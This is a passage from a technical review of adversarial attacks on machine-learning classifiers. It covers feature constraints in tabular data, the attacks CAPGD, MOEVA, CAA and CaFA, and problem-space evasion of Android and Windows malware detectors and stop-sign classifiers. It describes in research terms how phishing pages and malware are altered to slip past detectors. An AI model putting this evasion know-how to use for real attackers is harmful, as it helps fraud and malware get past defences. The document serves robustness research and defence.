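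If the lender also stores the ratio of debt to income, the single act of paying off card debt changes three columns. The total and the ratio are side-effect features, which change only because the record has to stay valid. An l1 distance should therefore count only the change in card debt.

Handling such rules badly can distort a robustness test in either direction. A sparse attack that breaks them succeeds with inputs that no applicant could produce, so the classifier looks weaker than it is. An attack that respects them but may change only one feature can't reduce any debt, so the classifier looks robust to a change that anyone with the money could make.

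Freiesleben suggests that sparse changes to tabular data often preserve the dependencies between variables. He gives this as one reason why counterfactuals are less often adversarial for tabular data than for images. This is plausible when the changed feature is mostly independent of the others, as an email domain is, but it fails for columns computed from other columns, which are common in financial data.

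Changing one feature can make a record impossible if a related feature stays the same. In a credit card experiment, Ustun and colleagues report that a rejected customer could get approved by raising their most recent payment from $0 to $790. The model also uses the customer's largest payment over the past six months. If that was below $790, the suggested record is impossible, because the largest payment has to rise too. Their program lets users add logical rules, but the ones listed for this experiment don't link the two columns.

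### How often studies apply the constraints

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases in early 2025, followed up citations and identified 53 studies that propose attacks on tabular models. All 53 measured how often their attacks succeed, and 44 considered, at least to some extent, whether the resulting records were feasible.

| Kind of constraint | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Structural (types, ranges, valid categories) | 38 |
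| Mutability | 33 |
| Inter-feature | 28 |
| All three | 13 |

The last figure is doubtful. The review also reports that five studies handled only structural constraints and five only inter-feature ones. If these and the other counts are right, at least 21 studies must have handled all three. Either way, nearly half of the studies did not account for the rules between features, so their attacks could produce a total debt that doesn't equal the sum of the individual debts.

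Five studies allowed changes only to features with little effect on what the object does. This makes the attack less likely to break the object but excludes changes that a real attacker might make. Only six studies considered whether the true label stays the same. The review left out attacks that work on the original object before its features are extracted, so its counts are weak evidence about work on, for example, real malware files.

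Of the studies with inter-feature constraints, 19 enforced them explicitly, for example by correcting each altered record or using a constraint solver. Fourteen of these took the constraints from people who knew the domain, and five extracted them automatically from the data. Thirteen studies, some of which also used explicit constraints, relied on generative models that had learned what typical records look like. This is a weak safeguard. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models violated known constraints.

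Rules written by hand can be incomplete, in which case the attack finds impossible records. Rules extracted from data can be too strict, because a pattern in the data isn't necessarily a limit on what an attacker can do. Suppose every payment above $500 in the training data came from an account at least a month old. An algorithm might turn this into a constraint, but unless the bank blocks large payments from new accounts, a fraudster can still make one. An attack that obeyed the rule would miss these payments, even though the detector had no examples of them in training.

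## Attacks that search within the rules

Suppose a lender's model uses two columns, the number of credit accounts an applicant has open (A) and the number they have ever held (B). B includes open accounts, so A is at most B. The model's risk score falls by 2 for each open account and rises by 0.5 for each account ever held, and the lender rejects anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant who has held 10 accounts, 6 of which are still open, scores 10.

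An attack that ignores the rule raises A by 6. This changes only one feature and lowers the score to −2, but the record now shows 12 open accounts out of a total of 10. To avoid such records, an attack can penalise broken rules, repair the record during the search, or search only among valid records.

### One rule as a penalty and as a repair

The penalty for breaking "A is at most B" is max(0, A − B). It is 0 for any valid record and 2 for 12 open accounts out of 10. The attack minimises the score plus the penalty, but the result may still break the rule. Once A has passed B, each further open account adds 1 to the penalty but takes 2 off the score, so the total falls by 1.

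Tripling the penalty fixes this but creates another problem. Suppose the attack has reached 10 open accounts out of 10, with a score of 2. Raising A alone now adds more to the penalty than it subtracts from the score, and raising B alone makes the score worse. An attack that changes one feature at a time is stuck, although raising both by 2 would lower the score to −1.

A repair step lets the attack break the rule, then changes the record to make it valid again. There are several ways to repair a record with an impossible value such as 12 out of 10.

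| Repair | Open | Ever held | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A to B | 10 | 10 | 2 | Rejected |
| Meet halfway | 11 | 11 | 0.5 | Rejected |
| Raise B to A | 12 | 12 | −1 | Accepted |

Each repair has an l1 size of 2, so l1 distance can't be used to choose between them. The halfway repair is the smallest in l2, but it undoes the attack. Choosing a repair without considering the classifier can therefore make a successful attack fail.

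The integer programs for decision trees and for recourse consider only valid records, as does Kireev and colleagues' greedy search, so their results need no repair. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and a greedy search that changes one feature at a time can also get stuck at 10 out of 10.

### CAPGD, MOEVA and their combination

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines penalties, repairs and a genetic search to attack neural networks for tabular data. Its rules can compare any arithmetic expressions of the features and can refer to a feature's original value, so a rule can allow a feature to change in only one direction. The penalty for an equation is the gap between its two sides. The attack adds the penalties when several rules must all hold and uses the smallest when only one of them needs to.

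For example, a loan in their credit data runs for either 36 or 60 months, so the penalty is the distance to the nearer of the two. If an attack gradually increases the term from 36 months towards 60, the penalty rises to 12 at the midpoint, and this may push the term back towards 36 before it reaches 60.

CPGD, an earlier attack from the same group, subtracts such penalties from the classification error that projected gradient descent tries to increase. It lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in each of 20 tests. The newer version, CAPGD, makes four changes:

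- It starts with long steps and halves them at checkpoints if too few recent steps helped or the best result has stopped improving.
- It carries part of each step over into the next.
- It repairs equations after each step by recomputing the left-hand side from the right. If total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, it resets the total to that sum.
- It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, to reduce the risk of getting stuck among invalid records.

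The repair leaves inequalities such as "A is at most B" to the penalty. The repair made a clear difference only on the credit data, where TabNet's robust accuracy was 6% with it and 30% without it.

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's output probabilities. It keeps a population of altered records, produces 100 new ones per generation by mixing and mutating them, and discards the worst. It scores each record separately on the probability of the correct label, the size of the change and the total penalty, instead of adding these into one score. In the lending example, the population might contain the invalid 12 out of 10 and a failed attempt with 10 out of 12. Combining A from the first with B from the second gives 12 out of 12, which is valid and gets accepted.

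Because MOEVA keeps the goals separate, it can discard a valid attack in favour of records that do better on another goal. On one network it succeeded less often after 1,000 generations than after 100. Making the population ten times as large solved the problem but took 3.4 times as long.

The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records that CAPGD could not flip. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five neural networks for each of four data sets, with an l2 budget of 0.5. They altered only records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing links or loans the borrower didn't repay. The table shows the lowest and highest robust accuracy among the five networks, in per cent.

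| Data set | Features | Rules between features | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing links) | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4 | 10.9–72.6 | 17.5–58.2 | 8.9–58.0 |
| LCLD (loans) | 28 | 10 | 66.4–69.5 | 0.2–55.5 | 0.8–55.4 | 0.0–53.6 |
| WiDS (intensive-care patients) | 186 | 30 | 72.3–79.7 | 10.2–65.1 | 13.9–68.8 | 5.3–63.8 |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8 | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 | 0.0–95.3 |

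CAA was at least as strong as either of its parts in every test, and up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. Robustness varied widely between networks. On the loan data, robust accuracy under CAA was zero for RLN and 53.6% for STG.

Simonetto and colleagues also ran BF*, a graph search from the same line of work as Kireev and colleagues' attack. Against TabNet on the patient data, BF* took almost three hours and left robust accuracy at 73.1%, while CAA took 25 seconds and left it at 5.3%. But BF* doesn't handle rules between features, so many of its outputs may have failed only because they were invalid.

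The patient data are useful for testing algorithms but hard to interpret as a security problem, because it isn't clear who would want a model to predict that a dying patient will survive.

CAPGD did not reduce accuracy at all on the botnet data. These tests count an invalid result as correctly classified, so this means only that CAPGD found no valid attack. Of the 360 rules, 324 have the form "A is at most B". Two others each equate one sum of features with another and involve 90 features. CAPGD's repair can't fix violations of these two because it needs a single feature on the left-hand side.

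MOEVA did better, especially when it ran longer. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of generations from 100 to 1,000, RLN's robust accuracy fell from 94.0% to 0.0%, and that of VIME, another of the five networks, fell from 40.8% to 0.2%. The rules had made attacks on these two networks harder to find but hadn't ruled them out. TabTransformer and STG stayed above 95%, which could mean that they are robust or that the search was still too short.

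Because the perturbation budget is measured in l2, these results show how well an attack can follow the rules, but not how many features it has to change.

### CaFA's mined rules and sparse changes

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues also try to change few features, and they extract the rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Their attack begins with TabPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tabular data. TabPGD scales each step to the feature's range and rounds whole-number features. For a categorical feature, it sums the gradients from all steps so far and switches to the category with the largest total.

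TabPGD changes each numeric feature by at most 1/30 of its range. If payments in the data run from $0 to $30,000, the attack can change a payment by up to $1,000. CaFA then looks for the changed feature that contributes least, freezes it at its original value and runs TabPGD again. It repeats this for up to 30 rounds.

CaFA therefore measures cost in two ways, by the largest change relative to a feature's range and by the number of changed features. Neither requires knowing what each change would cost the attacker, but both are crude substitutes for that information. Switching to a new card counts the same as switching to a new email domain. A single payment of $300,000 in the data would raise the limit on changes to the amount from $1,000 to $10,000, even though nothing about the attacker had changed.

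The rules, called denial constraints, come from database research, where they help find errors. Each one lists conditions that can't all hold at once for a pair of rows. CaFA compares the altered row with rows from the training data. For example, a web page whose links are all empty can't also have links to other sites. The mining software allows a violation rate of up to 1% per rule, so a few odd rows don't eliminate a useful rule.

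Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the mined rules and compared sets of different sizes on bank customer data. They measured how many genuine rows each set accepted. They also altered valid rows to break one of four rules known to hold, and measured how often the mined rules detected the error. One of the four rules is that a customer the bank has never contacted has no result from an earlier campaign.

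| Number of rules | Genuine rows accepted | Broken rows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

CaFA uses a set of 5,000 rules, chosen as the best balance. If an altered row breaks any of these rules, CaFA passes it to a solver, which may change up to half of the features. CaFA looks for the smallest number of features the solver must change to satisfy every rule.

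The table shows the results for a neural network that detects phishing pages from ten features, in per cent of attacked rows.

| Attack | Fools the model | Obeys the mined rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projected gradient descent | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CPGD (with penalties) | 99.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| MOEVA | 57.0 | 80.2 | 43.5 |
| TabPGD | 99.8 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| TabPGD with solver | 78.5 | 88.5 | 67.0 |
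| TabPGD with freezing | 94.0 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| CaFA (TabPGD with both) | 63.5 | 93.3 | 58.5 |

Plain projected gradient descent would get a perfect score on a test that counted only misclassifications, but 99.7% of its results broke the mined rules, which genuine pages satisfied 95.4% of the time. The violations are partly due to the attack's very loose budget. Ben-Tov and colleagues let it change a feature by up to 100, even though some of the phishing features are proportions between 0 and 1.

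Freezing features raised the share of valid results from 19% to 50%, even though this version of the attack had no access to the mined rules. The original row usually obeys the rules, so an attack that changes fewer features has fewer chances to break one. Sparsity had the opposite effect in the earlier debt example, where changing only the total always broke the equation. Sparse changes probably help when most rules are loose and hurt when the attack changes a feature that appears in an exact equation.

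The solver fixes most of the remaining violations without using the model, so it undoes some attacks, as the halfway repair did in the lending example. The share of rows that fooled the model fell from 94% to 63.5%. Freezing cut the average number of changed features among successful, valid attacks from 5.5 to 3.1, but it also lowered the success rate from 67.0% to 58.5%.

An earlier study by Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that rules between features make models considerably harder to attack. They mined rules differently from CaFA, and their attacks succeeded on at most 60% of phishing rows. With rules mined by their method, CaFA succeeded on 87.6%. Much of the apparent protection was due to the weakness of the earlier attacks, as with the l1 defences that Croce and Hein retested.

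Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to make the computed changes by hand on 11 real phishing pages. They succeeded with none of the results from plain projected gradient descent, three from TabPGD and six from CaFA. For one of the six, they made the URL one character longer with one fewer digit, and added a command that opens an email, hidden in code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before.

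CaFA also managed six without the mined rules, so the rules didn't help keep changes sparse in this small test. The miner had found simple relationships, such as that a URL can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of links.

### Models that need no training, and more benchmarks

Researchers have since used CAA to test tabular foundation models, a newer kind of network trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. These models make predictions for a new task from a set of labelled rows given as context, without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the same l2 budget of 0.5. They left out the botnet data because the models can't handle that many features. The table gives the accuracy of both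 models, boosted trees (XGBoost) and STG before and after CAA, in per cent.

| Model | Loans | Phishing links | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models are far less robust than STG. They are about as robust as boosted trees overall, and somewhat more robust on phishing links. Their general training seems to give them no special protection.

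The choice of attack again mattered on phishing links, where TabICL kept 82.9% robust accuracy against the gradient attack CAPGD but only 20.2% against CAA. A test using only gradient attacks would have made it look like the most robust model in the study. Even 20.2% may overstate its robustness, since the robust accuracy of both foundation models on this data set more than halved when Djilani and colleagues raised MOEVA's generations from 50 to 200.

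An attacker can fool a foundation model without access to it. On the loan data, attacks computed on VIME left the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL with 9.9% and 8.8% robust accuracy, about the same as direct attacks did. Attacks computed on a foundation model also transfer to other models to some extent. Those computed on TabPFNv2 lowered XGBoost's accuracy on phishing links from 97.4% to 53.1%. A foundation model is a convenient substitute classifier because an attacker with some labelled rows can use it straight away.

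Djilani and colleagues didn't use CaFA because its rule miner couldn't handle the large number of constraints in their data sets. The data sets in CaFA's own tests had at most 13 features.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on whether a person would notice the changes. It compares five attacks on four models and eleven data sets. Besides attack success, it measures how close the altered row is to the original, how many features changed, how well the row fits the data distribution, and how much the attack disturbed features that normally vary little.

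Closeness and sparsity measures don't establish that a record is possible, since one whose debts no longer add up can still score well on both. The number of changed features can also depend more on the attack algorithm than on the model. The fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack, moves every feature with a nonzero slope by the same amount, so its perturbations are dense whichever model it attacks.

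In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested how much basic validity rules change attack results. They used 1,000 samples to attack a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from two numeric and two categorical features. The constrained attacks had to return whole numbers where appropriate and exactly one value for each categorical feature.

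| Attack | Predictions changed, no constraints | Predictions changed, with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| A2PM (designed for tables) | – | 89.2% |

Most of the unconstrained HopSkipJump results were impossible. Columns that should contain only 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739.

The constrained figures for HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack probably understate what a real attacker could do, because both attacks searched without constraints and corrected the result only at the end. Shirian and colleagues found the same weakness when they clipped image attacks afterwards. A2PM, which changes features in valid ways from the start, altered far more predictions and took 0.17 seconds instead of several minutes.

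Silva and colleagues combine such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, in which implausible attacks count for very little. In the worst case, the model scored 13 against the constrained attacks and A2PM, but 73 ("robust") against the unconstrained ones. The second score is higher because the unconstrained attacks produced almost nothing that counted, which isn't evidence that the model is robust. Silva and colleagues recognise this and warn that testing with unsuitable attacks can make a model look safe.

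The tests also had no rules linking one feature to another. The categorical features include the network protocol and the state of the connection, which can be "reset". TCP connections can be reset, but UDP has no such connections, so an attack that changes either feature on its own could still produce an impossible record.

### When the rules are wrong

In the lending example, the applicant can't reach 12 open accounts out of 12, even though that obeys the rule that A is at most B. They started with 6 open accounts out of 10, and the four closed ones stay in their history. They can open new accounts, each of which raises both A and B by one and lowers the score by 1.5. They would need seven, ending with 13 open accounts out of 17 and a score of −0.5.

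The missing rule is that B − A can't fall. Simonetto and colleagues' attack could enforce it, since their rules can refer to original values, but only if someone thinks to include it. A rule miner that has only one record of each person can't discover it, because 12 out of 12 is a possible record for someone else.

Leaving out rules can change the result completely. VIME had no robust accuracy left when CAPGD had to satisfy only the 34 botnet rules that limit the size of a packet, but it kept 95.1% when CAPGD had to satisfy all 360. The longer search reduced this to 0.2%, so the attack that ignored most of the rules had given nearly the right figure, but only by luck.

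Some of the rules CaFA mined were false, and false rules exclude attacks that would work. The mined rules rejected 4.6% of genuine rows in the phishing data set, 11.7% in the bank data set and 15.3% in the income data set.

On the bank data, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time with a rule set that caught few errors and about 30% of the time with the chosen set. The difference comes from excluding both impossible rows and some possible ones, and the success rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

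Rules written by hand can also be wrong. For the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues limited each feature to the range of values in the training set, but a new borrower could fall outside that range.

Range limits can also conflict with rules between features, and Simonetto and colleagues warn that these conflicts can lead to invalid results at large budgets. On the loan data, STG's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the attack's budget grew from 1 to 5, so the search must have missed attacks that it found with the smaller budget.

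A tester who is unsure about some of the rules can run the attack twice. The first run uses only rules that follow from a definition or a technical standard, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts. If those rules are correct, they allow every real attack, so a thorough search can overstate the threat but not understate it. The second run adds the rules that merely fit the data. If the success rate then falls as sharply as it did on the bank data, the model's apparent safety depends on rules that an attacker might be able to break.

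## From a changed feature vector to a working object

An attack on a feature vector produces a list of feature values, and the attacker still has to make an object that has those values and still works. Ben-Tov and colleagues could make CaFA's changes to only six of 11 real phishing pages, even though the attack had followed thousands of rules about how the features relate.

Computing features from an object is easy, but building an object from a feature vector is much harder. Many Android malware detectors check apps for a long list of items, such as permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions, and record a 1 for each item an app contains and a 0 for each it doesn't. Many different apps share the same vector, because a 1 for a function call doesn't indicate where the call is, what inputs it has or whether it ever runs. Other vectors match no working app, because some items on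 the list can't exist without others. Each item is also either present or absent, so an attacker can't move from one vector to the next by changing the app gradually.

A function φ maps an object z to its feature vector x = φ(z). An attacker who has found a vector x + δ with the wanted label still needs a real object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. For software, φ usually has no inverse and no gradient. Photographs are easier because the internal features a neural network computes from an image vary smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels and save the result as a new image.

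Windows programs have a strict layout, and careless edits break them. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, therefore require an altered malicious file to keep its format, still run and do the same harm, none of which a suitable feature vector guarantees.

### Four constraints on the object

Pierazzi and colleagues define a real attack as a sequence of transformations that turns the object z into one with the label the attacker wants and satisfies four constraints.

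| Constraint | Requirement | Photograph | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make every change | Pixel values stay whole numbers from 0 to 255 | The attacker may be able to add code but not remove any |
| Preserved semantics | The object still does what it did | People still see the same thing | The same input gives the same output |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the object finds nothing odd | The noise is too faint to notice | The code looks as if a programmer wrote it |
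| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives automatic cleaning before classification | It survives compression | It survives the removal of code that does nothing |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat semantics as preserved if the original and modified versions both pass a set of tests. Plausibility is harder to test automatically. In an earlier attack that disguised who wrote a piece of source code, the researchers asked developers to judge the result.

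The last constraint excludes attacks that depend on quirks a detector has learned by accident. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack that relied heavily on whether a PDF file contained fonts, which the malware detector had wrongly learned to treat as important. The detector's owner could easily correct this mistake. The source code attack avoided this weakness by leaving spaces and tabs alone, since any formatting tool would reset them.

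The constraints can also conflict. Adding code that never runs is a safe way to preserve a program's behaviour, but cleaning steps are designed to remove such code.

Constraints like these lead to the feature rules in earlier sections, such as the rule that PDF keyword counts can only rise. Other constraints on the object can't be expressed in terms of the features. For example, an attacker may need to keep an app about as large as harmless apps, but a feature-space attack can't enforce this if the detector doesn't record size.

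### Side effects of a single change

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app that scores above 0. A malicious app scores 3, and the feature for a map screen has a weight of −4. In feature space, adding that one feature is enough to evade the detector. But a working map also needs permission to read the phone's location, which raises the score by 1.5, and must load data from a web address, which lowers the score by 0.2. Adding the map to the real app therefore lowers its score by only 2.7, to 0.3, and the detector still flags it.

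The permission and the web address are side-effect features. Pierazzi and colleagues write the vector of the real object as x + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is every other change needed to keep the object valid. The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack.

The side effects also depend on the object. If another malicious app with a score of 3 already had permission to read the location, the same map would lower its score by 4.2 and get it past the detector. Anyone could calculate the new debt-to-income ratio in the loan example in advance, but Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to predict the exact side effects of a change to software.

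The side effects of changing an object can be compared to the projection step in a gradient attack, because a real attack also has to move from the ideal feature vector to one that a working object has. But no known formula gives this move, and the vectors of working objects may lie in several separate regions.

The analogy gives attackers a second reason to push the score well past the decision boundary, besides Biggio and colleagues' point that a defender can shift the threshold. An unlucky side effect can undo an attack that only just succeeds in feature space, but an attack with a larger margin can lose some of that margin and still succeed.

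### What a feature-space search can prove

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. If a real attack succeeds, the altered object's feature vector has the wanted label. The vector also satisfies every feature rule, since the rules follow from what the attacker can do to real objects, so it is a successful feature-space attack.

If a defender proves that no feature-space attack exists, for example with the exact method for decision trees, that also rules out every real attack, but only if all the feature rules follow from limits on the object. A budget of 20 changed features usually doesn't follow from such limits, so a proof that no attack succeeds with 20 changes doesn't cover an app whose author changes 60 features.

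A second theorem gives a condition under which a real attack certainly exists. There must be a successful feature-space attack, and the attacker must be able to produce every allowed feature change exactly, with no side effects. Digital images come close to this, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. If the condition holds for only some of the features, the attacker can restrict the search to those. (The proof builds each change from steps that alter one feature at a time. That wouldn't work for total debt, which can't change alone, although the theorem itself still holds.)

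The second condition is stronger than an attacker needs, since one successful change that someone can carry out is enough. Most software meets only the first condition. A feature-space attack exists, but the attacker can produce only some changes, and only a search among real objects can settle whether one of them works. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two kinds of search. One tries changes to the object and learns from the results, and the other uses the gradient to choose which change to try.

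### Two studies of Android malware

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, avoided most of these difficulties by allowing very few kinds of change. They used the DREBIN data set, which has 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps and records the presence or absence of 545,333 features. Their attack could only add features, and only those from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and the permissions it requests. An extra line there doesn't interfere with the rest of the app.

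They also set an l1 budget of 20, which here means 20 added features. They chose this limit to keep the modified apps plausible, not to estimate how many features an attacker could add. The average malicious app in the data has 62 features, and a quarter of malicious apps have more than 83, so an average one with 20 additions still looks ordinary.

Across 35 neural networks, greedy flipping within these limits let 35% to 84% of previously detected malware evade detection, adding 10.5 to 17.8 features on average. When Grosse and colleagues trained a network on manifest features alone, the success rate rose to as much as 99%, probably because the attacker could then add any feature the network used.

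An attack in this study may have failed only because it was limited to adding 20 features. The results don't show whether more additions would have disguised the app.

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that adding unused permissions preserves an app's behaviour but isn't robust to preprocessing, because a program can detect and remove these permissions before classification. They also consider a fixed limit of 20 features less realistic than constraints on the app itself.

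Their own attack adds code from harmless apps, together with the code it depends on, so each new feature appears in a realistic setting. The added code never runs, so the app behaves as before. They set no limit on the number of changed features and assumed that the attacker knows the detector's features and weights.

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that attackers have to change more features. Their data consisted of 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the researchers modified only those that the detector had caught.

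| Detector | Malware caught before the attack | Goal of the attack | Apps built without a tool error | Built apps that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,330 | Just past the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| Linear | 5,330 | Well past the threshold | 85.0% | 100% |
| Hardened | 4,108 | Just past the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Hardened | 4,108 | Well past the threshold | 73.3% | 100% |

Every app the software managed to build got past its detector. The code change usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Before any attack, the hardened detector missed 31% of the malware at the threshold used here, compared with 10% for the ordinary detector.

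Pierazzi and colleagues exclude tool errors from the success rate because the errors result from bugs in a research prototype. That is reasonable for judging whether such attacks are possible, but an attacker with the same software would have failed on about one app in five, even in the easier attack on the hardened detector.

The evidence for the four constraints is uneven. Pierazzi and colleagues installed the altered apps on a simulated phone and checked that they started, but relied on the design of the attack to preserve the malicious behaviour. They judged plausibility by comparing statistics of the altered apps with those of harmless ones, not by asking analysts to inspect them, and found that the vast majority fell within the normal range. The attack can't evade a detector based on what an app does when it runs, because the added code never runs.

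### Why a feature budget overestimated robustness

Attackers have to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, as its designers intended. Pierazzi and colleagues report an average of more than 50. A test with a budget of 20 would probably count most such attacks as failures and make the detector look robust.

For this attacker, however, a single piece of added code can bring many features with it, so changing 50 features doesn't take 50 times as much work as changing one. Suppose each piece brings 15 new features. An attack that changes 60 features then takes four pieces, but a budget of 20 features allows only one. Pierazzi and colleagues found that apps altered to evade the hardened detector had more changed features than apps altered to evade the ordinary one, but the two groups had similar statistics.

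They conclude that measuring the attacker's effort with lₚ norms overestimates the defence's robustness. Adding up a price for changing each feature, as Kireev and colleagues do, would overestimate the effort for the same reason.

A feature budget can also make a detector look weaker than it is, because the budget allows combinations of changes that no working app could have.

The number of changed features still shows how widely a classifier spreads its reliance across features, and it gives a common scale for comparing two attack algorithms on the same detector. It is also somewhat related to practical difficulty. In Pierazzi and colleagues' tests, the tool failed on 10.5% of apps when the attack aimed just past the ordinary detector's threshold and on 19.6% when it aimed just past the hardened detector's, presumably because more added code gives more opportunities for error.

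Counting changed features works best when each feature takes a separate action to change. A fraudster who buys a new device, email domain and card makes three purchases, so the number of changed features is informative even when the prices are unknown. Where one action changes dozens of features, counting actions makes more sense.

### An l1 penalty that finds where to put the stickers

In a physical attack, l1 can help the attacker find a change that is possible to make. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered stop signs so that neural networks classified them as speed limit signs. The attacker can change the sign but not the image inside a car's camera. The background changes as the car approaches, the camera may not pick up faint noise, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The altered sign should also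 look like ordinary vandalism, so that nobody removes it.

The attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + the average over photographs i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere. J measures how far the network's output is from the target label y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". The average covers photographs taken at different distances and angles, as well as artificially altered versions, and Tᵢ fits the perturbation to the sign's position in each image. NPS penalises colours that the printer can't produce. The first term penalises large perturbations, and λ sets its weight.

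Eykholt and colleagues first searched for a perturbation using a mask that covered the whole sign and an l1 penalty on the size of the change. As in the toy fraud detector, the l1 penalty concentrated the change where it had the most effect, which showed them where the sign was most vulnerable. They then restricted the mask to those areas and repeated the search with an l2 penalty. The switch makes sense because a sticker is a solid patch, not a scatter of pixels.

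They tested the signs at 15 combinations of distance and angle. Black and white stickers arranged like abstract art made the first network classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every stationary test. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On a second network, similar stickers produced the target label ("Speed Limit 80") in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames. A single sticker made a third network classify a microwave as a phone in nine of ten photographs.

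Graffiti-style stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in only 10 of the 15 positions. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that the letters may not have matched the vulnerable areas. If so, making the stickers look plausible moved them away from where the l1 search would have put them. They report that the mask's position affects the attack, but they don't compare against randomly placed stickers, so it isn't clear how much the l1 step contributed.

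The success rates also depend on preprocessing. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image by hand before classification, so that the sign filled it as in the images they had used to compute the attack. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the first network and 60% on the second. The networks still gave a wrong label of any kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

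The choice of network is a bigger limitation. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), self-driving cars more commonly use object detectors, which have to find the sign in the whole scene, than classifiers that receive a cropped image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in its title, and Eykholt's group had shared its data for the work. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack could fool a detector too. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) raises the more practical objection that attacks on physical objects require the attacker to alter every object separately, and people can see the change.

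### What later tests have confirmed

Researchers still use the four constraints, but later tests show that an attack's strength depends on details of both the detector and the search.

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the defence that won a competition run by Microsoft. Five attackers had to get 50 malicious Windows programs past three defences while seeing only whether each file was classified as malicious. The organisers ran the altered programs to check that they behaved as before, which is a stricter test than checking that an app starts. Of the working programs that evaded at least one defence, 23% evaded the winner, 58% the runner-up and 94% a standard detector. These percentages can be used to rank the defences, but they aren't the probability that any one attempt succeeds.

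An automated search that added content from harmless files to unused parts of a program never got past the winning defence. The defence checked for content in normally empty areas and included a model whose score can't fall when features are added. Additions are an easy way to evade detection only as long as the defender doesn't look for them, which is why robustness to preprocessing matters. One team still got all 50 programs past the winner by hiding the malicious content from any analysis that doesn't run the program. Quiring and colleagues observe that most attackers relied on expert knowledge rather than systematically attacking the model, much as Apruzzese and colleagues found with phishing.

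*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison on Android, with 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 and seven detectors. In the main tests, the attackers see only the detector's label, have 20 queries per app, and plan their changes on a substitute classifier. McFadden and colleagues note that earlier studies often varied both the available modifications and the method of choosing among them at the same time, so they gave every attack the same modifications. The table shows success rates in per cent when the substitute was of the same type as the target but trained on other data.

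| Method of choosing changes | Linear detector | Sec-SVM | DRMD | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.2 | 54.3 | 16.8 | 62.6 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method | 99.1 | 98.7 | 25.2 | 77.7 |
| REPLICANT | 99.1 | 98.2 | 90.2 | 96.6 |

The earlier result also held on the first two detectors, with newer apps and a less informed attacker. Hardening made almost no difference to an attacker with a good way of choosing changes, but it reduced the success rate of random choices from 74% to 54%. Having to change more features hinders an attacker who doesn't know which ones matter.

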